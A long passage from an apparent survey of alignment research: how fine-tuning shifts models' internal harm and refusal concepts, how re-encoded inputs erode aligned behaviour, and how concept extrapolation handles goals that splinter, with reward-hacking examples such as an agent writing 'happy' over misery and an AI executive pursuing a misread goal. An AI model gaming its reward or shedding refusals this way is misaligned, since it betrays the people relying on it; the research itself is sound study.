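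Even if two models represented everything identically, their representations would not show where a concept's boundary lies. Suppose models A and B assign identical vectors to everything, so their neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1. Both place a mechanical trout closest to the trout and next closest to the carp. An agent told to protect fish still has to know whether the mechanical trout counts as a fish. The shared vectors don't determine this, because they are compatible with many boundaries that separate the carp and the trout from the fork and the spoon, and only some of those boundaries include the mechanical trout. Similarly, two models may both represent a threat quoted word for word in a court report as very similar to the original, but whether a rule against threats should cover the quotation depends on what the rule is for.

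Finding the same concept in two models also does not confirm that it is a human concept. Demichelis discusses a classifier that mistook snow for wolves. Two such classifiers could share a "wolf" direction that transferred perfectly between them. A model that represents toxicity well enough to avoid it can also use that representation to produce it.

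## Whether a value concept survives further training

An agent that revises its own concepts is more like one network before and after further training than like two separately trained networks. Developers routinely train a finished language model further, for example to improve its mathematics, without meaning to change what it refuses to do or how it treats people. If that training changes the model's internal concept of harm, developers need to know whether the model still avoids the same things.

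### Measuring a concept twice

To find a concept direction, researchers collect inputs that differ in the concept, such as flattering and frank answers to the same questions. They record the network's activations at one layer and subtract the averages of the two groups:

d = μ₊ − μ₋.

After the further training, they run the same inputs through the network again and compare the new result, d₁, with the original, d₀. The ratio of their lengths, |d₁| / |d₀|, shows whether the two groups have moved closer together or further apart. The cosine of the angle between d₀ and d₁ shows whether the direction has turned. Neither number determines the other. If d₀ is (4, 0) and d₁ is (2, 0), the ratio is 0.5 and the cosine is 1. If d₁ is instead (0, 4), the ratio is 1 and the cosine is 0.

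The researchers also give the model the same behavioural tests before and after training and record how its scores change. With enough trained models, they can check whether the models whose concepts moved most also changed most in behaviour.

### Training on mathematics and code

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) makes this comparison for four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. All four had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Elcock and colleagues trained them further on mathematics or programming problems, using three methods.

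Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions. A second version, which they tried on two of the models, adds a penalty for diverging from the original model:

L = L_SFT + β · D(new ‖ old),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used, here between the two models' probabilities for the next token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions and an automatic checker rewards the correct ones.

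The behavioural tests covered 15 traits, including refusal, truthfulness, bias and willingness to accept correction, for 60 comparisons across the four models. SFT changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, with individual changes ranging from −26 to +18, and about as many scores rose as fell. RLVR changed them by 1.5 points on average. In the two models trained with the penalty, the strongest setting reduced average drift on a more detailed set of scores to 2.3 points, from 4.7 under plain SFT. The penalty pulls the model back towards its old behaviour whether the change was good or bad, so it also undoes some improvements. RLVR's smaller changes may be partly due to other settings, because those runs also included a small divergence penalty and used a learning rate two to four times lower than SFT.

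Elcock and colleagues then measured the length ratio for seven concepts, each at the layer that best separated its two groups of examples. SFT shortened several directions, notably those for refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly preserved them. The change in length correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
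| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence) | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

These correlations are strong, but their intervals are probably too narrow. The widths imply about twenty trained checkpoints per concept, many of which started from the same model and so are not independent. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and dataset only once.

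The negative signs are harder to interpret. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the score may run in the opposite direction, which could explain them. They also suggest that a direction may encode the absence of a behaviour, but that can't explain a negative correlation with a distance, since swapping the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged. Another possible explanation is that the power-seeking test makes the model choose between two answers. A model that has become worse at distinguishing the answers may choose more randomly, which improves its score if it used to choose the power-seeking answer more often and worsens it otherwise.

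The length ratio ignores rotation, so the study doesn't show whether the concepts still pointed the same way. Elcock and colleagues did find that some behaviours, such as sycophancy, partly recovered while the representations kept moving away from the original, so a model can return towards its old behaviour without restoring its old internal state.

### Which concepts move, and which collapse

If training for good behaviour worked by changing a model's values, one might expect moral concepts to change more than factual ones. *MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each pair was meant to consist of a model trained to follow instructions and the same model after preference alignment, which trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better. The study compared 18 concepts, such as justice, peace and war, using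 20,439 prompts.

Their main measure, which they call torsion, concerns how activations turn from one layer to the next. Let C_ℓ be the table of activations at layer ℓ, with one row for each of T tokens and the average row subtracted. They compute

M = C_ℓᵀ C_{ℓ+1} / T,  torsion = ‖(M − Mᵀ) / 2‖.

Subtracting Mᵀ removes the symmetric part of M and keeps the part that behaves like a rotation. On average, torsion shifted by 1.74 for normative concepts and 1.47 for factual ones. War, which the benchmark classes as factual, shifted more than any other concept. Saha and colleagues think the measure follows how morally contested a concept is, whatever the benchmark labels it.

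The control for this result was weak. Comparing a model with itself gave shifts below 0.0001, which rules out rounding errors but doesn't show that preference alignment caused the pattern, because an equal amount of training on neutral text might also have moved the normative concepts more. For two of the four pairs, Mistral and Llama, an appendix lists the same published model as both the "before" and the "after". If that is right, these pairs should have shown almost no shift, yet the paper reports average shifts between 0.0016 and 0.0078 for them. Either the appendix is wrong or something other than alignment produced the shifts. Even the genuine shifts would be small, since the raw torsion started between 0.97 and 0.99.

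Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, studied concept collapse, in which a model loses the differences between concepts. They induced it by training a small Llama model to treat every word in a set as meaning "to go to an aquarium". They then compared the model's arrangement of 284 example uses of words with the original model's arrangement and with an artificial one in which all the words are equally far apart. As the training became more aggressive, the model's arrangement became less like the original and more like the artificial one. The method can therefore detect collapse that is deliberately induced.

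They also applied it to ordinary training, using 358 word uses and 30 of the 267 published checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model. Half of the checkpoints came from the main stage of training, where the arrangement drifted away from that of the untrained network but varied from one checkpoint to the next. The others came from three runs of a later stage, where the arrangement settled as the learning rate fell to zero. This would be expected of almost any property of a network, because the weights hardly change when the learning rate is low.

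The words tested were ordinary, such as "break", "run" and "play", so the results don't directly concern values. The method also compares only the shape of each arrangement, without tracking which point belongs to which word. If training made "cut" and "play" trade places, the shape would stay the same and the method would detect no change. De Blanc's score had the same weakness with the sealed lamp, where it did not distinguish lit from dark.

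### How a direction can mislead

Suppose that a network refuses a request when w · h is greater than 1. Here h is the network's internal state, reduced to two numbers, and w contains the weights that later layers apply to it. Harmless requests produce the state (0, 0). Training could change the treatment of harmful requests in these ways:

| | State for a harmful request | w | w · h | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
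| Before training | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| Training changes only w | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | No |
| Training turns both | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |

When only w changes, the direction from harmless to harmful stays the same, so the length ratio and the cosine are both 1. A probe can still identify harmful requests, but the network no longer uses the concept in its choice and has stopped refusing them. When w and the direction turn together, the cosine drops to 0, but the network refuses the same requests as before.

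Further training can also change what a direction represents while leaving it useful. The direction might still separate the researchers' harmful examples from their harmless ones, but by detecting alarming words rather than harm. The researchers would still call it the harmfulness direction. If the network's choices still depended on it, the network's behaviour would look unchanged until someone made a dangerous request in mild language.

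### Recognising harm without refusing

There is good evidence that real networks can keep a concept and stop acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and a direction for refusal slightly later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for refused harmful requests at the earlier position and those for accepted harmless requests at the later one.

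To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The right answer was no. When the activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction still tended to produce "no", which is also how a refusal begins. A refusal direction can therefore change what a model does without changing its assessment of the request.

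Zhao and colleagues then looked at models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests and found that the models' internal recognition of harm had barely changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a similar result for three models that write code. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in a test. But probes on their late layers still had an AUC above 0.97, meaning the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time.

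The researchers trained new probes after fine-tuning, so the scores show that the information was still there, but not whether it was in the same place. A probe may also do some of the classifying itself, so a high score is weaker evidence of an intact concept than Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment, which changed the models' own answers.

Whether two concepts look distinct can also depend on the layer measured. *HARC* (2026) compares the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones, so a researcher who measured only a middle layer could easily mistake them for a single concept.

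### Behaviour that returns by another route

Training can also restore a behaviour without restoring the direction that used to control it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress the direction associated with refusal. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning the models on a general dataset, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, raised the rate to 61% but undid only 0.4% of the edit on average.

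A researcher who monitored only the old direction would have seen almost no change and concluded that the models still complied. Glass and colleagues suggest that they may have used other circuits that they already had. With a different dataset and a form of reinforcement learning, refusals stayed at 7%, so the return depends on what the further training rewards. (They warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, since the data also differed.)

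*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives causal evidence about the opposite kind of drift, in which harmless training makes a model more harmful. Removing a mechanism for producing harmful responses from three models before this training made their later harmfulness scores 32% to 88% lower than without the removal. Much of the drift therefore seems to depend on an ability the models already had. The experiment tested how the models produce harmful responses, so it doesn't show what happened to their concept of harm.

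### Ability carries over better than aligned behaviour

A network can also be given familiar content in an unfamiliar form. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) re-encoded the inputs to eight models using fixed, reversible rules designed to preserve meaning. The models first learned the new form through fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues then compared the models' behaviour and their performance on ordinary tasks in both forms.

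The models often kept most of their ability but lost more of their aligned behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, lost between 0 and 7.3 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43%. The effect was not limited to refusals:

| | Sycophantic answers, original form | Sycophantic answers, re-encoded | Stereotyped answers, original form | Stereotyped answers, re-encoded |
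|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 68.7% | 2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 56% | 70.3% | 7.3% | 28.7% |

The pattern has exceptions. One model lost nearly all its ability at school mathematics, and another already gave harmful answers so often in the original form that the re-encoding made little difference. Each test used only 100 questions. Li and colleagues caution that task scores and rates of bad behaviour don't share a scale, so a seven-point fall in one can't be directly compared with a forty-point rise in the other.

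Still, a value attached to what a request means should apply equally in either form. The result suggests that part of the models' good behaviour depended on the form of the input, much as the diamond maximiser's first utility function depended on the number 6. Li and colleagues don't determine the mechanism. A model might recover the full meaning, recognise the harm and fail to act on it, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Or it might learn a shallower mapping that is good enough for the task but doesn't activate its concept of harm. A harmfulness probe on the re-encoded requests would be a first step towards distinguishing these possibilities.

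### Steering the concept after training

To find out whether a concept still guides a model's choices, a researcher has to change the concept and observe what the model chooses. A correlation between drift in the concept and the model's behaviour isn't enough to establish this.

Before the further training, she would find the direction d₀, push the activations along it by a fixed amount α, and record the change in how often the model makes a given choice:

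E₀ = P(choice | pushed along d₀) − P(choice | not pushed).

After training, she would repeat this with the old direction d₀ and with d₁, the direction found again in the trained model. She would also try random directions of the same length, because any large push can disrupt a network. Finally, she would repeat everything on a copy trained for just as long on neutral text.

Steering shows whether a direction affects choices, but not what the direction stands for. So she also needs cases that separate the concept from likely substitutes. For harmfulness, these could include harmless requests with alarming words, like the one about killing the lights, and harmful requests in mild language. The possibilities would then look roughly like this:

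| What happened to the concept | Pushing along d₀ | Pushing along d₁ | How d₁ sorts the separating cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact and in use | Changes choices | Changes choices | As before |
| Intact but unused | Little effect on choices | Little effect on choices | As before |
| Moved but still in use | Little effect on choices | Changes choices | As before |
| Replaced under the same label | Could go either way | Changes choices | Differently |

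If steering the concept has little effect on the model's choices, she should check that it still changes the model's answer when she asks directly whether a request is harmful. If it does, the steering was strong enough to alter the assessment, and the link from assessment to choice must be broken. The concept she steers should also be the thing valued or avoided, such as harm. If she steers a model towards refusal and it refuses, that is little evidence about its values.

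None of these studies has run the whole test on a value concept. Elcock and colleagues didn't intervene on the concepts they measured, and Saha and colleagues leave steering and similar interventions to future work. Glass and colleagues intervened before the further training rather than after.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to running this test. In the original chat models, steering requests along the harmfulness direction could produce refusals, the kind of effect E₀ measures. They also found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still recognised harm. Steering those models along the same direction, and comparing the effect on refusals with E₀, would show whether fine-tuning had weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. For ordinary training on mathematics or code, Elcock and colleagues already have the directions and the trained checkpoints, so adding steering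 would not require training new models.

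## Extending a goal to cases its old concepts did not separate

A network can keep a concept intact through further training and still meet cases that the concept doesn't settle. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because someone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay. Modern surgeons can stop a patient's heart without causing either of these. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that uses the old definition and would therefore arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

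Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI describe this with four terms. Most human concepts refer to a collection of features that usually occur together. When the features stop occurring together, the label applies less well, which they call model splintering. A goal that depends on the concept can then stop making sense too, which they call value splintering. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new cases while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They call this value extrapolation when the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward.

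The terms cover more than the ontology shifts in the first section. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a new physics. Some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. He gives temperature as an example of a concept with several. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, but the idea of how hot a day feels comes from the same old concept.

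The terms suggest a procedure in which the agent has to notice that features that used to occur together no longer do, produce several ways of extending the concept, and then either act cautiously or ask someone which extension is right.

### Smiling faces and the word "happy"

Armstrong's example in the interview is an AI that earns reward for pictures of happy people. In the training images, every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written across it, and every picture of anyone else has the word "sad". Later the AI gains the ability to change the text, and it starts to encounter pictures in which the face and the word don't match.

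Armstrong discusses two classifiers that fit the training images, one that goes by the face and one that goes by the text. Two more fit just as well, one that requires both signs of happiness and one that accepts either:

| Image | Training label | Face | Text | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, "sad" | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad |
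| Smiling, "sad" | None | Happy | Sad | Sad | Happy |
| Not smiling, "happy" | None | Sad | Happy | Sad | Happy |

An agent that uses the text classifier can earn full reward by writing "happy" over pictures of misery.

Let E be the set of cases on which the goal was defined, and E′ the larger set that the agent now faces. The goal has splintered if it has two extensions, V₁ and V₂, with

V₁(x) = V₂(x) for every x in E, but V₁(x) ≠ V₂(x) for some x in E′.

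Any goal has absurd extensions, such as valuing every smiling face except one particular photograph, so Armstrong counts only extensions that are reasonably simple in the new model's terms. He admits that this makes splintering a matter of degree.

He also points out that an agent can miss the problem by updating in small steps. Suppose the AI can at first read the text in pictures but can't make out faces. The only natural way to extend its rule to new pictures is to keep reading the text. If it later learns to see faces and asks only how to extend its current rule, the rule will seem to need no extension because it is already about text. The AI would have to go back to the original labelled images to find that the labels might have been about faces. An agent should therefore check each new model against the original training cases as well as against its last translation.

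### Training several heads to disagree

Ordinary training produces only one of the possible classifiers, usually the one that relies on the most obvious feature. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, since each tends to find the same feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed DivDis, a method that searches for the alternatives. One network turns an image into a list of features, and several small output layers, called heads, each classify the image from those features. Every head has to fit the labelled images, and the heads also have to give different answers on a second, unlabelled set of images.

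Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labelled images. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. R(fᵢ) stops a head from giving every new image the same label. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

Suppose the unlabelled set contains 25 pictures of each of the four kinds in the table. A face head and a text head then have a mutual information of 0 bits, while two text heads have 1 bit. A "both" head and an "either" head have 0.12 bits, and a face head and a "both" head have 0.31. Training lowers mutual information, so it favours face and text over any other pair in the table. Lee, Yao and Finn chose this measure over simple disagreement because a text head and a head that always gives the opposite answer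 would disagree on every new picture while relying on the same feature. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two identical text heads.

Once the heads differ, a person labels a few of the images on which they differ most, and the researchers keep the head that gets these right. A person can also choose a head by looking at which parts of an image each one relies on, which requires no labels from the new set.

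Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis, which trains a network's heads to differ, on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land behind it. The new photographs included the other combinations. Each method was scored on the combination it handled worst. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, against 34.8% for two ordinary networks combined. Letting a person choose between the two ordinary networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. On tasks of this kind, DivDis with four new labels did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128.

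### The coin at the end of the level

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent with a goal in *CoinRun*, a simple platform game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the right" earn the same reward. In the test levels the coin can be anywhere.

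An agent trained in the usual way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent mostly got the coin by accident. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues' agent used an algorithm called ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and compared what it saw with the situations that had earned reward in training. From this it produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at one typical picture for each candidate and choose. After that choice, and some practice in the new levels using the chosen candidate as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another version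 didn't ask and instead maximised the average of the two candidates. It got the coin in 65.42%. (The next section discusses when averaging is a good rule.)

These results show that the agent could recover the intended goal from a single choice, and Armstrong and colleagues confirmed that it turned back for coins it had passed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give one figure for each agent and don't indicate how much it would vary if they retrained the agent. They also don't report results for a standard agent given the same extra practice in the new levels, so some of the gain may come from practice. The choice between a coin and a wall is also easy for anyone who knows the game.

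### How often the features come apart

DivDis has trouble with most real data because the old features still agree most of the time. Suppose the face and the word disagree in only 10 of 100 new pictures. If each of two heads calls half the pictures happy, they are independent only if they disagree on 50, and at least 40 of those must be pictures where the face and the word match. The correct pair, with one head tracking the face and the other the word, has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so training pushes the heads away from it. A rival method, D-BAT, does worse here because it rewards disagreement on all 100 pictures.

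*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a version of ACE in which the designer states a minimum share of new cases on which the concepts disagree, say 10%. The algorithm picks the five pictures for which it is most likely that the first head answers "happy" and the second "sad", and five more for the opposite pattern. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those ten, then repeats the selection. It does not train them to disagree on the rest. Small accidental differences between the heads grow into different concepts. If the stated minimum is no higher than the true rate, a pair of heads in which one classifies by the face and the other by the text reaches the lowest possible training loss.

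Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images and text, changing how often the two concepts disagreed. With the minimum disagreement rate set at 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was 10% and became less accurate as the rate rose. With the minimum set at 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. A designer therefore needs some idea of how often the concepts will disagree, although Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate this without labels. They scored the methods by using the correct answers to match each head to a concept, so the scores measure whether the right head was among those produced, not whether a person would have picked it.

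ACE was also competitive with existing methods on a benchmark for detecting when a system has tampered with its sensors, a problem close to that of the vault and its fake picture. It achieved this even without using the sensor readings that might have been tampered with. The result is encouraging for the vault problem, but the benchmark's makers knew which cases involved tampering.

Modifying a trained network can also reveal alternatives. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained image classifier and searches for settings that keep its accuracy but change its individual answers. The method needs no retraining, so a designer could use it to check whether several concepts could produce a finished classifier's score.

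### What the heads cannot supply

Choosing among the heads only helps if one of them is right. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied DivDis and D-BAT and found that success depended heavily on what the network had learned beforehand. Switching from the best architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Changing the mix of unlabelled images lowered it by up to 30 points. With the same labelled images, they could choose unlabelled images that made one architecture succeed and another do no better than guessing, or the reverse. They saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads.

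A similar limit appears with language models. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put many heads on a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. They then used a few labelled examples from a particular user or task to set each head's weight:

w_k ∝ exp(−L_k),

where L_k can be the number of examples that head k gets wrong. Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7, so a head with three more mistakes than another ends up with a twentieth of its weight. Examples on which all the heads agree don't change the weights. Reweighting towards harmless answers raised accuracy on a test of harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%, while retraining a model on examples of harmlessness reached 73.3%. Lee, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting can recover a target that lies beyond what the heads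 cover.

Missing concepts also make splintering harder to notice. In a picture of a miserable actor smiling broadly, captioned "happy", the face head and the text head agree, and so do "both" and "either", because none of them represents how the actor feels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about groups of automatic judges, which may all be confident in the same wrong answer. If a designer discards the cases on which the judges disagree, she can lose cases that are merely difficult and keep those on which the judges are confidently wrong. An agent that searches for high scores would be drawn to the cases she keeps by mistake.

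Armstrong is more hopeful about this than the image experiments alone justify. He believes that an AI with a good model of the world, trained on videos of happy people, could find the hypothesis that the goal concerns the people and not the videos. The video hypothesis will always fit the training data best, but he expects the people hypothesis to fit second best, far ahead of hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he hasn't proved this.

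### How quickly the alternatives multiply

In another of Armstrong's examples, each training image has two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so the data allow hundreds of extensions.

The number grows faster than the number of features. Suppose k yes-or-no features always agree in training. The labels then cover two combinations, all yes and all no, and leave 2ᵏ − 2 open. Each open combination could have either label, so the number of classifiers that fit is

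2^(2ᵏ − 2).

Two features allow the four classifiers in the table, three allow 64, and four allow 16,384. If every combination of k features can occur and any classifier is possible, a person has to label all 2ᵏ − 2 open combinations to identify the intended classifier. That is 14 labels for four features and 1,022 for ten.

Even with two features, one label may not identify the intended concept. If someone says that a smiling person with the word "sad" is happy, this rules out "text" and "both", but leaves "face" and "either". A single choice was enough in CoinRun only because the algorithm had offered two candidates.

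Armstrong answers that new data show which alternatives matter. If the new images differ only by swapping whole digits, the system doesn't need to separate a zero's left curve from its right. Lee, Yao and Finn build this into their definition by treating two classifiers as equivalent if they agree on every unlabelled image. This keeps the list of alternatives short, but an agent that can rearrange the curves may later produce images on which these "equivalent" classifiers disagree.

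A designer can also shorten the list by assuming that happiness depends on one feature alone. This rules out "both" and "either", so one label is enough. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies more generally when two models that agree on all the observed cases must also agree on the unobserved ones. As with the guaranteed translator for the vault, the answer requires assumptions, here about how the unobserved cases relate to the observed ones.

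### When people have no settled answer

All these methods end by asking someone, which only works if that person has an answer. Stuart Armstrong wrote a story to test whether they always do. A company trains an AI chief executive on examples of good and bad decisions, with the goal of raising the share price. The AI turns the company over to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. But, as the AI planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen to them supportively and manage their social media accounts very well.

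Two concepts splinter in this story. In training, serving the shareholders meant raising the share price, but the AI has served them while sending the price to zero. Armstrong considers this unexpected but manageable, because someone could try to compare the value of the bears with the value of the lost shares. It is harder to say whether making the bears was wrong. Armstrong says he needs to think more and know more, particularly about whether the bears can suffer and what they want.

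People would probably judge the bears by analogy. Someone who thinks first of pets may approve of them, while someone who thinks first of servants who can't leave may not. Armstrong accepts that the answer can depend on which analogy comes to mind first and on how the person heard about the case. If so, when an agent shows someone two pictures and asks her to choose, the order of the pictures may determine her answer. Asking again in a different order would reveal the problem, but more questions of the same kind wouldn't solve it, because she may have had no earlier opinion to uncover.

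Disagreement between people is easier to represent. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) includes a scheme that trains each model in a group only on the labels of its own human annotator. Differences between the models then reflect differences between people, which an average would hide. But the scheme can't separate one person's competing analogies unless she labels the examples once under each analogy.

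Armstrong thinks people handle such cases reasonably well. Their conclusions vary, but few would decide that the moral thing to do is to hack the stock ticker. He wants AI systems to learn this skill, and he thinks a powerful system will inevitably need it, because almost any large plan will have side effects that nobody has considered before.

### Preserving a value or improving it

So far, a good extension has meant one that keeps the goal's old meaning. A designer wants this because she gave the agent the goal to have it pursued, and she can't rely on the agent if it revises the goal whenever it learns something.

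People often think that learning should change what they value. If someone discovers that lobsters feel pain and begins to care how they die, that change is not a malfunction. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extrapolation is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He concedes that the result may flatly contradict what the phrase's writers intended, but he sees a fairly direct historical development from one to the other.

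Someone who favours preservation can reply that the value never changed. On this account, the authors valued equality among people capable of governing themselves but were wrong about who was capable, and their successors corrected the mistake and applied the same value more accurately. This may be true of some of the authors. But others may have valued men's authority for its own sake, and no fact about women's abilities would have changed their minds. In the eighteenth century the two values led to the same voting laws, much as the face and the text led to the same labels.

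Armstrong doubts that there was always a fact about which of the separated values people really held. He compares the case to contraception. People once valued enjoying sex and having children as part of one bundle, and reliable contraception separated the two. Many people now say that enjoying sex was valuable in itself all along, but some still disagree, and a survey before contraception would have found mixed answers. Armstrong concludes that what people call their true values are, at least partly, the ones that happened to survive and were called true afterwards. In the interview he also denies that human value has a "true essence" to be found, so he thinks no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail.

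If he is right, some questions about whether a value survived are indeterminate in the sense used earlier. Some extensions can still be better than others. "Votes for women" and "votes for men over six feet tall" both depart from what the authors intended, but only the first is supported by an argument that starts from something they accepted.

De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Researchers who like this idea disagree about what to study. Some think people cope well with new concepts because of how they learn during their lives, and want to find out how that learning works. Armstrong would rather extract the method people use, because habits formed in ordinary human surroundings may fail in very different ones. He compares this to arithmetic, where people may grasp numbers under five by instinct but needed the rules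 of addition to go further. Either approach would describe how people revise their values without showing which revisions were improvements, and people have also convinced themselves that cruelty was right by extending old values to new cases.

An agent's approval after the change does not show that it extended its goal correctly, because an agent that came to value the word "happy" on pictures would also approve of having done so. Requiring approval beforehand is too strict, since it would have ruled out votes for women. A more useful check is to ask how the change came about, and whether the earlier person would have recognised what she learned as relevant. Someone who already cared about pain passes this check if she starts to care about lobsters because she learned that they feel pain, but not if a drug made her fond of them.

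An agent that acts on people's behalf can keep its goal while those people revise the concepts in it. When doctors and legislators revise the definition of death, an agent whose job is to prevent deaths should adopt the revision, because its goal was to serve the people who use the concept. This works only while the agent isn't steering those people. The bears in Armstrong's story, for example, are good listeners and run their owners' social media accounts, so after a year with them the shareholders might well say that making the bears was right.

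## Choosing an action when several translations remain possible

An agent sometimes has to act while several translations of its goal still fit, because the person who set the goal is away or would take too long to answer. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as planning with an uncertain reward. Since the 1970s, philosophers have worked on a close relative called moral uncertainty, the question of what someone should do when they aren't sure which moral theory is true.

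Suppose a lake holds 200 trout and 100 lampreys, eel-shaped animals without jaws that feed on the trout. The owner has told an agent to have as many fish in the lake as possible by the end of the year, and the agent doesn't know whether "fish" includes lampreys. Its credences, the probabilities it gives to the two translations, are 0.85 that lampreys don't count and 0.15 that they do. The budget covers one job. Job X, clearing silt from the gravel where trout lay their eggs, would add 10 trout. Job Y, treating the water with a chemical, would kill 70 lampreys and so add 20 trout. Measured against doing nothing, the options are worth:

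| | If lampreys don't count (0.85) | If lampreys count (0.15) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X: clear the gravel | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y: use the chemical | 20 | −50 | 9.5 | −50 |

### Averages, worst cases and vetoes

An agent that acted only on its favourite translation would choose Y and ignore a 15% chance of losing 50 fish. An agent that maximises expected value chooses X, but only just. If its credence that lampreys don't count rose above 6/7, or about 0.857, it would switch to Y. (De Blanc's φ averages in the same way when it returns probabilities, although his weights measure how well the states fit.)

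The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest value is highest, which is again X. It doesn't use the credences, so it would still choose X if the agent were 99.9% sure that lampreys don't count, even though Y would then have an expected value of 19.93.

A veto rule allows only actions that beat doing nothing on every translation, which excludes Y and allows X. When several actions pass, the veto rule and the worst-case rule can lead to different choices. Suppose a job W is worth 40 if lampreys don't count and 1 if they do. The veto rule allows both W and X, so the agent can take W for its higher expected value of 34.15. The worst-case rule selects X, because W might be worth only 1. Both rules are very sensitive to the list of candidate translations, since a far-fetched one with a credence of one in a million can block an action as effectively as a likely one.

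### When the candidates share no unit

Averaging made sense because both translations count fish. They have the form U ∘ φ₁ and U ∘ φ₂, with the same U, so one unit is one fish in both.

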